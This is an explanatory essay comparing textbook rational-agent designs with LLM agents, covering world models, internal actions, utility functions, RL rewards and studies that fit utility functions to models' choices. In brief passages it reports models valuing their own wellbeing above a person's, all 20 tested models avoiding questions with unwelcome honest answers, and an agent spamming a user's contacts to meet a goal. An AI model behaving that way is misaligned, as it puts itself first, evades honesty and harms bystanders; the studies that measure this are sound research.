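Gemini led overall but not in every domain. It solved all 45 tasks in one domain, where Scorpion Maidu solved 30, but only 16 in another, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The models also used far more computing power than the planners, which ran on a single processor core and typically needed only seconds. The planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan.

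With random names, Gemini often identified four of the domains from their structure, so similar problems in its training data may have helped. It never identified the other four, yet the random names lowered its total there by only seven tasks. Familiarity with the puzzles therefore can't explain most of its success.

These results show that language models can produce long, correct plans, but not how they do it. Gemini's written reasoning gives some evidence. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. This procedure solves any Blocksworld problem without comparing alternatives, so a model can solve very large problems without a search. In other cases, it used more general problem-solving techniques.

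A correct plan also depends on a correct description of the world, which the PDDL files supplied. A booking site doesn't come with a complete list of what each action will do, so the flight-booking agent has to rely on the tool descriptions and on what its model learned in training.

Better models also reduce the need for an external planner. *Large Language Models for Planning* (2025) cites earlier findings that models were much better at translating problems into planning languages than at solving them, which supports LLM+P's division of labour. In La Malfa and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 alone solved 33% of Mystery Blocksworld problems, and adding a planner raised this to 100%. Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% on its own and gained almost nothing from the planner. The planner didn't help either model much with scheduling meetings and trips, which mostly requires satisfying several constraints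 at once.

### Do capable agents need a world model?

A goal-based agent needs a transition model, but most LLM agents have no module for one. A theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) implies that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent must have learned one anyway.

The environment must have a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent must be able to observe the full state and get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states must not change over time. The agent receives goals made up of subgoals, such as "reach state X, then state Y". For every such goal with up to n subgoals, where n is more than 1, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. The theorem does not depend on how the agent works or how it was trained.

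Suppose P is the true probability that an action leads from one particular state to another. Then it is possible to calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most:

```
|P̂ − P|  ≤  √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )
```

In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals, such as making an outcome occur at most k times in n attempts or making it occur more than k times. Its first action reveals which goal it is pursuing, and a capable agent will pursue the one more likely to succeed. Repeating the choice with different values of k narrows down the probability of the outcome.

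For example, if an outcome has a probability of 10%, n is 51 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 6 percentage points. If n is 201, it is within about 3. Agents that can pursue longer goals must therefore have more accurate models. Rare outcomes are harder to recover. If the probability is 1% and n is 51, the estimate could be off by 2 percentage points, twice the probability itself.

Richens and colleagues also prove that the result doesn't hold for agents whose goals concern only the immediate outcome of their next action. Such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

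The theorem covers only fully observed environments, so it doesn't apply to the flight-booking agent, which can't see what other buyers are doing. It also proves only that an agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model, not that the agent uses a model to plan. A vast table of the best action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem's conditions, so one could extract a world model from it, even though an agent using the table would only look up answers.

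The theorem therefore doesn't imply that every capable agent is goal-based in the textbook's sense. Someone may be able to reconstruct a transition model from an agent's choices even if the agent's program doesn't explicitly contain that model or use it to make decisions.

### From actuators to tools

A textbook agent acts through actuators, which the 1995 chapter calls "effectors". The taxi can steer, accelerate, brake and talk to its passenger. An LLM agent acts mainly through tools, which Wang and colleagues divide into databases, other models and interfaces to other software. ChemCrow, an agent for chemistry research, has 17 tools designed by experts.

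A tool's description also serves as a partial transition model. From "Books the flight and charges the saved card," the LLM can predict what a call will change. A designer can add an action by writing a function and a description, whereas a textbook planner needs a formal account of the action's conditions and effects. But if the description omits an effect, such as the charge to the card, the LLM has to infer it and may miss it.

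Wang and colleagues identify two ways an agent can produce actions, by following a plan it has already made or by drawing on its memory. GITM, for instance, first checks whether it has completed a similar subgoal and, if so, reuses the actions that worked. This resembles a condition–action rule learned from experience, although the survey describes GITM as an agent with a planning module.

Their action module is broader than a set of actuators. Besides tools, its action space includes the language model's internal knowledge, under which they list planning, conversation and common sense. These are abilities rather than actions, and planning already has its own module. Actions can change the agent itself, for example by creating new memories or plans, as well as the environment.

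### Internal actions in CoALA

CoALA more clearly separates actions that affect the outside world, which Sumers and colleagues call "grounding" actions, from three kinds of internal action.

| Kind of action | What it does | In the flight-booking agent | Textbook counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Interacts with the outside world | Calls the booking tool | Action through an actuator |
| Retrieval | Copies information from long-term to working memory | Looks up the user's seat preference | Computation |
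| Reasoning | Uses the language model to update working memory | Compares the landing times | Computation |
| Learning | Writes to long-term memory | Saves a note that the user missed a connection | Memory update or learning element |

In the textbook, thinking is how the agent program chooses an action, and the skeleton program updates its memory automatically on every call. But in CoALA, an agent can choose whether to look something up, think further or save a note. ReAct likewise treats thoughts as actions because the model can produce either a thought or a tool call next.

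Calling these operations actions makes it easier to consider that each call to a language model takes time and money, and that a false note in long-term memory can affect many later decisions. A designer can also set permissions for each kind of action. Sumers and colleagues suggest that a shopping assistant should be able to save its conversations with customers but only read the list of products, since it has no reason to change the stock. They also recommend considering the smallest set of actions that is enough for the task, because more possible actions make each decision harder.

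The textbook's distinction between thinking and acting remains useful for judging an agent. A performance measure scores the states of the environment, so thinking affects the score only through the agent's later actions or the time the thinking takes. For example, an agent buying a ticket may pay more if fares rise while it deliberates.

### Where the agent ends

Once an agent has both internal and external actions, a designer needs a way to tell them apart. This is easy for a taxi, which has a physical body, but harder for software. Looking something up in Wikipedia, for example, could count as consulting the agent's memory or as observing its environment.

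Sumers and colleagues propose two criteria, controllability and coupling. Something is controllable if only the agent can change it. Live Wikipedia is part of the environment because other people can edit it, but an offline copy that only the agent can write to counts as internal memory. Similarly, running code in the agent's own virtual environment is a reasoning action, but running it on an outside machine, which may have security weaknesses, is a grounding action.

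Whether several components form one agent or more depends partly on how tightly they are coupled. Suppose one prompt proposes flights and another evaluates them. The two prompts are parts of a single agent if a designer wrote them to work together and each depends on the other, but it may make more sense to describe them as two agents if each would be useful separately.

The controllability test determines whether the flight-booking agent should reread its notes about the user before relying on them. If only the agent can edit the notes, it can assume that they still contain what it wrote. If they are in a document that the user's family can also edit, they belong to the environment and may have changed.

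The two criteria, controllability and coupling, can also conflict. Many agents use a language model that runs on another company's servers, and the company can change or withdraw it. By the controllability test, the model would be part of the environment. But the agent's prompts and loop depend closely on the model, and the agent could not choose actions without it, so coupling is a better guide in this case.

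## The explicit utility function disappears from the diagrams

In their 1995 chapter, Russell and Norvig draw a goal-based agent with a box labelled "What it will be like if I do action A". Their diagram of a utility-based agent adds a box labelled "How happy I will be in such a state", which uses a utility function. In surveys of LLM agents, planning modules sometimes predict results, but most of the diagrams have no part for judging how good a predicted result would be.

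### Expected utility

A utility-based agent that is unsure what its actions will lead to compares their expected utilities:

```
EU(a) = Σ P(s | a, e) × U(s)      # add up over every possible outcome s
choose the action a with the highest EU(a)
```

P(s | a, e) is the probability of outcome s if the agent takes action a, given its evidence e, and U(s) is the utility of that outcome.

Suppose the flight-booking agent is planning a second trip to Lisbon and finds two flights:

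| Flight | Fare | Chance of arriving on time |
|---|---|---|
| A | £200 | 95% |
| B | £120 | 70% |

The user's utility function gives 100 points for arriving on time and subtracts 0.2 points for every pound spent. Flight A is therefore worth 60 points if it is on time and −40 if it is late.

```
A:  0.95 × (100 − 40)  +  0.05 × (0 − 40)  =  55
B:  0.70 × (100 − 24)  +  0.30 × (0 − 24)  =  46
```

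The agent books flight A. For a user with less money to spare, who loses 0.4 points per pound spent, A scores 15 and B scores 22, so the agent books B. The flights and their probabilities are the same in both cases.

The goal "get to Lisbon" doesn't determine which flight to book, because both flights achieve it. More specific goals run into the two problems that Russell and Norvig describe. First, goals can conflict. If the user wants to arrive on time and spend little, A is better for punctuality and B for cost. Second, the outcome is uncertain, because neither flight is sure to be on time. The agent could book whichever flight is more likely to arrive on time, but it would then choose A even at £2,000.

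A designer might try to repair this with a rule such as "book the cheapest flight with at least a 90% chance of arriving on time". For these two flights, the rule gives the same answer as the utility function with 0.2 points per pound. The answers differ if there is a third flight at £60 with an 89% chance. The rule still selects A, although the new flight has a higher expected utility of 77.

The choice of flight depends on the utility function's exchange rate between punctuality and money, so doubling every number would not change it. Flight A costs £80 more than flight B and raises the chance of arriving on time by 25 percentage points. A is the better choice if arriving on time is worth more than 80 ÷ 0.25 = £320 to the user. Arriving on time is worth £500 at 0.2 points per pound, which favours A, and £250 at 0.4, which favours B.

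### Utility, value and reward in the surveys

The surveys do use the words "utility", "value" and "reward", but usually for something other than a function that ranks outcomes inside the agent.

| Source | Word | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | Utility | How useful an agent is to people, measured mainly by its success rate |
| Xi and colleagues | Values | Honesty, harmlessness and suitability for a particular culture or context |
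| Xi and colleagues | Reward function | A representation of what a speaker prefers |
| Wang and colleagues | Expected utility | One system's basis for deciding when to help a weaker model |
| Wang and colleagues | Reward | Feedback for a system that sets its own goals, and a score in evaluations |
| Wang and colleagues | Values | Moral values that an agent should have or imitate |
| Sumers and colleagues | Utility | The benefit of further planning |
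| Sumers and colleagues | Value | A score for a candidate action |
| Arunkumar and colleagues | Reward | Guidance from models that score an agent's steps, discussed under learning |

In Xi and colleagues' survey, "Utility" is a heading in the discussion of evaluation. The word there has its everyday meaning of usefulness, so it corresponds to the textbook's performance measure.

Wang and colleagues open their survey with a 1997 definition by Franklin and Graesser, in which an agent acts "in pursuit of its own agenda", but none of the survey's four modules is specifically for the agenda. The phrase "expected utility" appears in the description of a system in which a large language model teaches a weaker one, stepping in only when the expected utility of doing so justifies it. A utility-based agent makes this kind of calculation, but Wang and colleagues include the system as an example of how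 agents improve, separately from their account of agents' components.

The survey's planning module comes closer, because it covers several methods that generate alternatives and choose among them. They choose in very different ways:

| Method | Alternatives | Basis for choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistent chain of thought | Several lines of reasoning, each with an answer | The most frequent answer |
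| A planner that needs no worked examples | Several possible next steps | Closeness to an action the agent is able to take |
| Tree of Thoughts | Partial lines of reasoning | A language model's evaluation |
| RAP | Plans | Benefits in simulations with a world model |

If the flight-booking agent uses the method in the first row and three of its five lines of reasoning recommend flight B, it books B. The vote measures how often the model reaches that answer, which may have little to do with how much better B is for the user. RAP is the closest of these methods to the textbook design because it predicts a plan's outcome and estimates how good that outcome would be.

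Wang and colleagues also discuss why designers might need to change an agent's values. Developers usually train language models to follow a single set of acceptable values, but a realistic simulation of society also needs characters with bad ones. For instance, researchers might simulate someone planning a bombing to learn how to prevent it. Wang and colleagues suggest finding prompts that "realign" the model for each purpose. With a utility-based agent, the designer could give each character a different utility function and leave the rest of the program alone.

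### Deciding whether to take an umbrella

Xi and colleagues illustrate their framework with a person who asks whether it will rain. The perception module converts the question into a form the language model can use. The brain reasons from the current weather and online forecasts, and the action module hands the person an umbrella.

Whether a person who has seen the forecast takes an umbrella depends on how much they mind getting wet and how much they mind carrying an umbrella. Suppose they lose 10 points by getting wet and 2 by carrying an umbrella. Without the umbrella, their expected loss is 10 times the probability of rain, so the umbrella is worth taking if that probability is above 20%. For someone who loses 5 points by carrying it, the threshold is 50%.

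Elsewhere in the survey, Xi and colleagues warn that an agent without common sense might fail to bring an umbrella in heavy rain. Almost everyone's preferences lead to the same choice in heavy rain, so knowing what umbrellas are for is enough. If the forecast gives a 30% chance of rain, the right action differs between these two people, and knowledge about weather or umbrellas can't determine what each should do.

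### Reward functions for unstated preferences

Xi and colleagues' survey comes closest to a utility function in its discussion of language. People often leave their preferences unstated or express them vaguely. Xi and colleagues write that an agent should turn such implied meanings into a reward function, which it can then use to choose what the speaker would prefer in a new situation.

Xi and colleagues describe several sources of evidence for this function. People can compare options, perhaps giving their reasons, or comment in their own words. An agent can also infer from descriptions of actions the rewards that would explain them. They cite a proposal by Jeon and colleagues to treat human behaviour in general as a choice from an implicit set of options. On this view, what someone chose not to do is also evidence of what they want.

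The user's past bookings could supply such evidence. Suppose the user once paid £80 extra to raise the chance of arriving on time by 25 percentage points, and on another trip refused to pay £90 extra for 20 points. If the user's preferences are stable, arriving on time is worth at least 80 ÷ 0.25 = £320 and at most 90 ÷ 0.20 = £450. The agent can now judge flights it has never seen before:

| Extra fare | Increase in the chance of arriving on time | Price of certainty at this rate | Decision |
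|---|---|---|---|
| £50 | 20 points | £250 | Pay |
| £80 | 20 points | £400 | Unclear, so ask the user |
| £100 | 20 points | £500 | Don't pay |

A reward function like this would serve the same purpose as the textbook's utility function. But Xi and colleagues discuss it under natural language interaction and text input, and don't mention it in their account of reasoning and planning, where an agent would use it to compare actions.

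### A POMDP without a reward

Arunkumar and colleagues define an LLM agent mathematically as a tuple with five elements:

```
agent = ⟨S, O, M, T, π⟩
```

S is the set of possible states, O the observations, M the agent's memory, T its tools or actions, and π its policy, the rule for choosing an action. At each step t, the agent goes through four operations, given here in simplified notation:

```
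Oₜ = Φ(Sₜ)                         # observe part of the state
Mₜ = μ(Mₜ₋₁, Oₜ, Zₜ₋₁, Eₜ₋₁)       # update memory
Zₜ ~ P(Z | Mₜ, Oₜ)                 # write a thought or plan
Aₜ ~ π(A | Zₜ, Mₜ)                 # choose an action
```

The environment then changes and produces feedback, E, which enters the memory at the next step. For the flight-booking agent, the feedback might be "payment failed", which describes what happened but doesn't include a score.

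Arunkumar and colleagues describe this agent as operating within a POMDP, the standard model of acting with incomplete information. A POMDP normally includes a reward function R, and the usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward:

```
maximise the expected value of  R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …
```

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The five-element tuple contains no reward function. A second tuple in the same survey lists the agent's core components, and it contains no reward function either.

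Without a reward, the definition gives no basis for ranking policies. An agent that always books the most expensive flight fits the definition as well as one that gets the user to Lisbon on time at a fair price.

The stronger defence of the omission is that the loop runs without a reward. Designers of LLM agents usually start with a language model that already produces reasonable actions, rather than calculating an optimal policy from a reward function. Arunkumar and colleagues present this as an advance on reinforcement learning agents, which depend on narrowly defined reward functions and need a lot of data for each new task. Builders of LLM agents can concentrate instead on prompts, tools and the software that coordinates them. A weaker defence is that rewards belong to the task and so have no place in a definition of the agent, but the tuple includes the states of the environment, which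 aren't part of the agent either.

Later in the survey, however, Arunkumar and colleagues give the example of an agent that cares only about completing its task and might spam everyone in a user's contact list to achieve a "networking" goal. The goal doesn't account for the annoyance to those contacts. They also report the OMNI project's suggestion that a truly autonomous agent would need an intrinsic motivation function, which standard language models lack, to decide what to learn next.

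Sumers and colleagues similarly leave out reward. They praise the Markov decision process, the fully observable counterpart of a POMDP, for giving reinforcement learning researchers a shared vocabulary of states, actions, rewards and transitions. Standard software libraries followed the same pattern, returning an observation and a reward after each action. Sumers and colleagues want equally useful abstractions for LLM agents and suggest memory, action and agent as examples.

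Huang and colleagues' definition of an agent has the same gap, since none of the mechanisms it lists is for evaluating outcomes.

### CoALA's decision cycle

CoALA, the framework that Sumers and colleagues propose, does include a step at which an agent could use a utility function. Its agents repeat a decision cycle:

```
repeat
    candidates ← PROPOSE(working memory)      # one or more actions
    values     ← EVALUATE(candidates)         # if there are several
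    action     ← SELECT(candidates, values)   # or reject them all and propose again
    EXECUTE(action)
    add any observation to working memory
```

The planning stage consists of proposing, evaluating and selecting actions. To propose actions, the agent usually reasons with its language model, perhaps after retrieving something from memory. If only a few actions are possible, it can consider them all. To evaluate the candidates, it assigns each a value, which can come from a hand-written rule, a learned function, the probability the language model assigns to a piece of text, or the model's reasoning about what would happen. The agent can then select the candidate with the highest value, choose at random in a way that favours higher values, or take a majority vote. The selected action either affects the outside world or writes to long-term memory.

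For the two flights, a designer could put the expected-utility formula in the evaluation step. The agent would calculate 55 for A and 46 for B and choose A, so it would be utility-based in the textbook's sense. CoALA also allows a prompt such as "Rate each flight from 1 to 10". That rating combines the chance of a delay and the importance of punctuality into one number. If the user became short of money, the designer would have no exchange rate between money and punctuality to adjust, and could only reword the prompt and see whether the ratings changed.

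Many agents skip evaluation altogether. Sumers and colleagues compare five:

| Agent | External environment | Long-term memory | Internal actions | Decision-making |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan | Physical | – | – | Evaluate |
| ReAct | Digital | – | Reason | Propose |
| Voyager | Digital | Procedural | Reason, retrieve, learn | Propose |
| Generative Agents | Digital, other agents | Episodic, semantic | Reason, retrieve, learn | Propose |
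| Tree of Thoughts | Digital, only to submit an answer | – | Reason | Propose, evaluate, select |

Adding modules to an agent evidently doesn't make it compare alternative actions before choosing one. Voyager and Generative Agents have the most memory and the widest range of internal actions, yet they don't make this comparison. The two agents that do have no entry in the long-term memory column, which leaves out the model's weights and any code the agent can't change.

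Voyager, which plays Minecraft, judges its actions only after taking them. If it has no current objective, it proposes one and writes code to achieve it. After running the code, it reasons about the feedback to decide whether it succeeded. If it did, it saves the code as a skill. Otherwise, it revises the code and tries again. This is a goal test on the actual outcome that can only return success or failure.

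SayCan, the kitchen robot, combines two scores for each of its skills. The language model estimates how useful the skill is for the request, and a learned value function estimates whether the robot can carry it out from where it is. Suppose someone asks for a snack after exercising, and the robot multiplies the scores:

| Skill | Usefulness | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the apple | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
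| Pick up the apple | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The robot goes to find the apple first because it can't pick up something it hasn't reached. The product of the probability of success and the usefulness score resembles an expected utility, with usefulness as the measure of how good success would be. But the usefulness score is based on how well the words for a skill fit the request, and doesn't measure how much the person would enjoy an apple compared with a banana, or how bad it would be to knock over a glass on the way.

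Tree of Thoughts evaluates partial solutions before deciding which to develop. It works on problems such as the game of 24, where the player has to make 24 from four numbers. A partial solution to such a puzzle is valuable only because it may lead to a correct answer, so there are no competing aims to trade off and a goal is enough.

Sumers and colleagues recommend that agents do more evaluation than most did when the paper was written. For a shopping assistant, they suggest an explicit step to consider whether the search results will satisfy the customer. They also want agents to estimate when further planning is worth the resources it uses.

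A utility function makes it possible to calculate such an estimate. Suppose the agent could investigate flight B's record before booking. It thinks there is an even chance of finding that B arrives on time 95% of the time or only 45% of the time, which together average 70%. With 0.2 points per pound, the calculation is:

```
Without the investigation:  book A                                =  55
If B turns out reliable:    book B,  95 − 24                      =  71
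If B turns out unreliable:  book A                                =  55
With the investigation:     0.5 × 71 + 0.5 × 55                    =  63
```

The information is worth 8 points, or £40, so the agent should investigate if doing so costs less than that. Russell and Norvig also regard gathering information as part of rationality, and give the example of looking both ways before crossing a busy road.

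An evaluation step doesn't guarantee good values. Sumers and colleagues list overconfidence, mismatches with human values and hallucinated self-evaluations among the obstacles to more complex decision-making. In the expected-utility formula, overconfidence makes the probabilities wrong and a mismatch with human values makes the utilities wrong. If the agent believed B had a 90% chance of arriving on time, B would score 66 and the agent would book the wrong flight, even with the user's preferences exactly right.

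Some designs have a separate module for this evaluation. Sumers and colleagues cite an architecture for general intelligence that the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. A world model predicts the results of possible actions, a cost module scores the predicted states, and the agent looks for actions that keep the cost low. The designer builds in some of the costs, and a trainable critic estimates future ones. Minimising a cost is the same as maximising its negative, so the cost module closely resembles the textbook's utility function. LeCun did not design the architecture around a language model.

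### Was the utility function dropped?

Only one of the textbook's four basic agent designs includes a utility function, so it would be misleading to say that agents in general have "dropped" it. The 1995 chapter's most general diagram shows an agent as a box with a question mark inside, connected to an environment by sensors and effectors, and the skeleton program has no performance measure. A general diagram of an LLM agent without a utility function is therefore consistent with the textbook's general account. However, the textbook goes on to show a design that has one, and most of the surveys don't.

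Any rational agent behaves as if it had a utility function, whether or not its program contains one. Russell and Norvig explain why, as does another AI textbook in a section called *Preferences and Utility*. That section starts from axioms about rational preferences and derives a theorem about how to measure those preferences. Anyone who rejects the theorem must also reject at least one of the axioms.

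A common axiom is that preferences aren't circular. If an agent preferred flight A to B, B to C, and C to A, no utility function could represent its preferences, because A's utility would have to be higher than itself.

An observer could study an LLM agent's choices just as the agent might study its user's. Suppose the agent will pay £80 extra to raise the chance of arriving on time by 25 percentage points, but never £90. It then behaves as if arriving on time were worth between £320 and £360, even if those numbers appear nowhere in its code, prompt or memory.

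This works only if the agent's choices are consistent. Wang and colleagues warn that small changes to a prompt can produce substantially different results. If an agent books whichever of the two flights comes first in the list, no exchange rate between money and punctuality explains its behaviour. An observer could still invent a utility function that rewards being first in the list, but it wouldn't represent anything the user wants. The theorem applies to rational agents, so a designer can't rely on it for an LLM agent, which may not be rational.

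Writing a utility function by hand is risky because it is easy to reward the wrong thing, as in Russell and Norvig's example of a vacuum cleaner that earns points for the dirt it picks up. The function in the flight example has a similar weakness because it counts only fares and punctuality. A £30 ticket with two nights in airports and a 95% chance of arriving on time would score 89, well above A and B. A language model would probably account for the fact that most people don't want to spend two nights in airports, without anyone adding this to a formula.

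The textbook's fourth edition responds to this difficulty by letting the agent be uncertain about what people want. Suppose the flight-booking agent thinks there is a 60% chance that its user loses 0.2 points per pound and a 40% chance that the user loses 0.4, with punctuality worth 100 points in both cases:

```
Book A:         0.6 × 55 + 0.4 × 15  =  39.0
Book B:         0.6 × 46 + 0.4 × 22  =  36.4
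Ask, then book: 0.6 × 55 + 0.4 × 22  =  41.8
```

Asking the user how much the fare matters is worth 2.8 points more than booking A immediately, so the agent should ask if the user's time and annoyance amount to less than 2.8 points. An LLM agent without a utility function may also ask, but that depends on its prompt and training, and its designer has no comparable calculation to check.

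## Where LLM agents weigh trade-offs instead

An LLM agent without a utility function still has to choose between a cheaper flight and a more punctual one, so something must determine how much punctuality is worth in money. Developers can shape this trade-off through the reward they use during training, and researchers can then look for it in the pattern of the trained model's choices. A designer can also add a step that scores the options before the agent acts.

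### Reward in training

Reinforcement learning is where the reward term missing from Arunkumar and colleagues' definition comes back. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, survey more than 500 works and describe an LLM agent in training as a POMDP with six elements:

```
⟨S, A, P, R, γ, O⟩
```

These are the states, actions, transition probabilities, reward function, discount factor and observations. The actions include ordinary text and structured commands such as tool calls.

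Zhang and colleagues contrast this with an older way of training language models, in which the model receives one prompt, writes one response and gets one score. The score comes from a program that checks the answer or from a reward model, a neural network that predicts which responses people would prefer. An agent instead takes many steps, and its reward can arrive at any of them:

```
R(s, a) =  r_task   when the agent completes the task
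           r_sub    for progress at a single step
           0        otherwise
```

Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the expected total of these rewards, with later ones discounted. REINFORCE, one of the earliest algorithms for this, works roughly as follows:

1. Run the agent several times with its current weights.
2. Add up the reward from each run and subtract a baseline, such as the average.
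3. Change the weights so that the actions in runs above the baseline become more probable and those in runs below it become less probable.

Suppose a designer trains the flight-booking agent on the two flights to Lisbon from the previous section. The reward is 100 points for arriving on time, minus 0.2 points for every pound spent. At first, the agent books each flight half the time, so its average reward is 50.5, which serves as the baseline.

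| Flight | Reward if on time | Reward if late | Average reward | Average minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (£200, 95% on time) | 60 | −40 | 55 | +4.5 |
| B (£120, 70% on time) | 76 | −24 | 46 | −4.5 |

Over many runs, training makes the agent more likely to book flight A. Over a few runs, it may make the agent less likely to do so, because flight B earns 76 points when it is on time and flight A never earns more than 60. Zhang and colleagues list this noise and the need for many samples among REINFORCE's drawbacks.

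Once training ends, the agent no longer needs the reward function. The software calls the model, the model outputs a booking for flight A, and no step calculates 55 or 46. The reward function served as a performance measure during training, which produced a policy that tends to score well on it.

This makes the trade-off hard to change. For a user who loses 0.4 points per pound, flight B is better, but the trained agent will still book A unless it has learned to respond to what users say about money. To teach it that, the designer would have to train it on users with different budgets, describe each user's preferences in the prompt and reward the agent according to them.

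### Rewards that only test for success

A reward function need not involve trade-offs between outcomes. Zhang and colleagues' examples of rewards include passing a software test and satisfying a program that verifies the answer. These are closer to the textbook's goals than to its utilities. Likewise, a reward of 1 point for any Friday booking to Lisbon would give the flight-booking agent no reason to favour either flight A or flight B.

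The discount factor still introduces a trade-off, between the chance of success and the number of steps. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 counts as about 0.81 if it arrives on the fifth step and 0.63 if it arrives on the tenth:

```
70% chance of success in 5 steps:    0.70 × 0.95⁴  ≈  0.57
90% chance of success in 10 steps:   0.90 × 0.95⁹  ≈  0.57
```

These two ways of working would score about equally in training, although most travellers would prefer to wait a little longer for a more reliable agent. A designer who sets γ for technical reasons also sets how much extra waiting a gain in reliability is worth, perhaps without noticing.

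Zhang and colleagues organise their survey around six capabilities: planning, tool use, memory, reasoning, self-improvement and perception. Other surveys list similar modules. Zhang and colleagues include the reward in the mathematics of training rather than among the agent's parts. They leave out training for human values, such as teaching a model to refuse harmful requests, so their survey covers only some of the rewards that shape an agent's choices.

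### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

After training, the trade-offs are in the model's weights, where nobody can read them directly. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to recover them from the model's choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed pairs of these to 23 language models and asked each model which outcome it would prefer, with instructions to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options to estimate the probability that a model chooses one outcome over the other.

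To turn these probabilities into utilities, they assumed that each outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next along a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then:

```
P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )
```

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which converts the scaled difference into a probability. If x has a mean of 1.0, y has a mean of 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 73% of the time. A computer searches for the means and variances that best match the answers. If the result also predicts answers left out of the fitting, one utility function describes the choices well.

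Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit improved as models became larger and more capable:

- **Fewer circular preferences.** In the largest models, the chance that three random outcomes formed a circle was below 1%.
- **More consistent treatment of risk.** The utility of a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100, came closer to the average utility of its possible results.
- **More agreement with free answers.** Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

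Some of the fitted preferences were disturbing. For each country, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving different numbers of lives, then compared the curves to find how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. By this calculation, one Japanese life had about the same utility for GPT-4o as ten American lives. The model's own wellbeing also had a higher utility than that of a middle-class American.

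To test whether superficial changes affected the results, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into other languages, added typos, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long passages of software code. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities stayed highly correlated across these variations. When later researchers made larger changes, the preferences were much less stable.

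### Allowing a neutral answer

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the comparison of lives from different countries, using GPT-4o. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, the model favoured some countries over others, as in the original study. When they added a midpoint meaning "no preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, so all 11 countries received the same score.

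One possible explanation is that a model with no preference picks whichever option comes first. Mazeika and colleagues had noticed this habit and treated it as a sign of indifference. This order effect averages out when both orders count equally, but Khan and colleagues also ran each comparison in both orders, and the ranking still appeared on the four-point scale. Forcing a choice can apparently make a model break ties consistently between options it otherwise rates as equal.

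Agents often face forced choices. The flight-booking agent, for example, has to pick one flight, so a consistent tie-breaker could affect many bookings. That consistency doesn't show that the agent has a strong preference or would give up much to satisfy it.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. They compared how a model ranked the values in the abstract with the values it favoured in concrete dilemmas. The correlation between the two depended heavily on the permitted answers:

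| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Correlation varied widely between models |
| "Equal preference" or "depends" allowed | Forced choice | Correlation rose, from about 0.2 to 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| "Equal preference" or "depends" allowed | "Equal preference" or "depends" allowed | Correlation near zero or negative for many models |

When the abstract questions allowed neutral answers, models gave them between 48% and 100% of the time. Excluding these answers left only the clearer preferences, which better matched the models' choices in the dilemmas. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, many models made so few definite choices that the rankings meant little. The same model can therefore look consistent or inconsistent depending on how the questions are asked.

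### Making an option slightly better

If an agent would rather give its user a direct flight than a hotel upgrade, it should still choose the flight when the flight also has more legroom. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar tested this kind of consistency in *Incoherent Values?* (2026). They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. After checking the versions for ambiguity, they kept 100 sets and compared every version with 30 unrelated statements.

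If an outcome improves, a coherent model should choose it at least as often as before. On average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the seven-version sequences met this condition. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning did best, at 80.1%. The models could identify the better version, since they chose it about 97% of the time when comparing two versions of the same outcome directly.

The test is strict, since one small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. The models did well on a less strict measure of how closely a steadily rising or falling curve fits the results, with an average R² of 0.93. Their choices usually moved in the right direction but were unreliable for small differences. Agents often face small differences, such as when two flights are an hour and £20 apart.

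Model size didn't reliably help, but written reasoning did, at least among three sizes of GPT-5.4:

| Model | Coherent sequences without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

By contrast, *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models and found that more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. The results are compatible because the tests differ. A model can rank a fixed list of tasks without contradicting itself and still respond erratically when someone improves one item on the list. Ajayi and colleagues also note that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size.

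### From stated preferences to behaviour

Most of these studies ask a model what it would prefer, and the answer has no consequences. The 2025 study *Alignment Revisited* moved closer to real decisions by placing models in detailed scenarios. In one, the model controlled a trolley heading towards five people. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues object that such choices are still hypothetical.

In their own experiments, a model chose between two tasks and then had to do the one it picked. Models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when the task was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative. All 20 models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Probably nobody deliberately put this second preference into a reward function, but it could affect an agent that decides which of a user's questions to deal with first.

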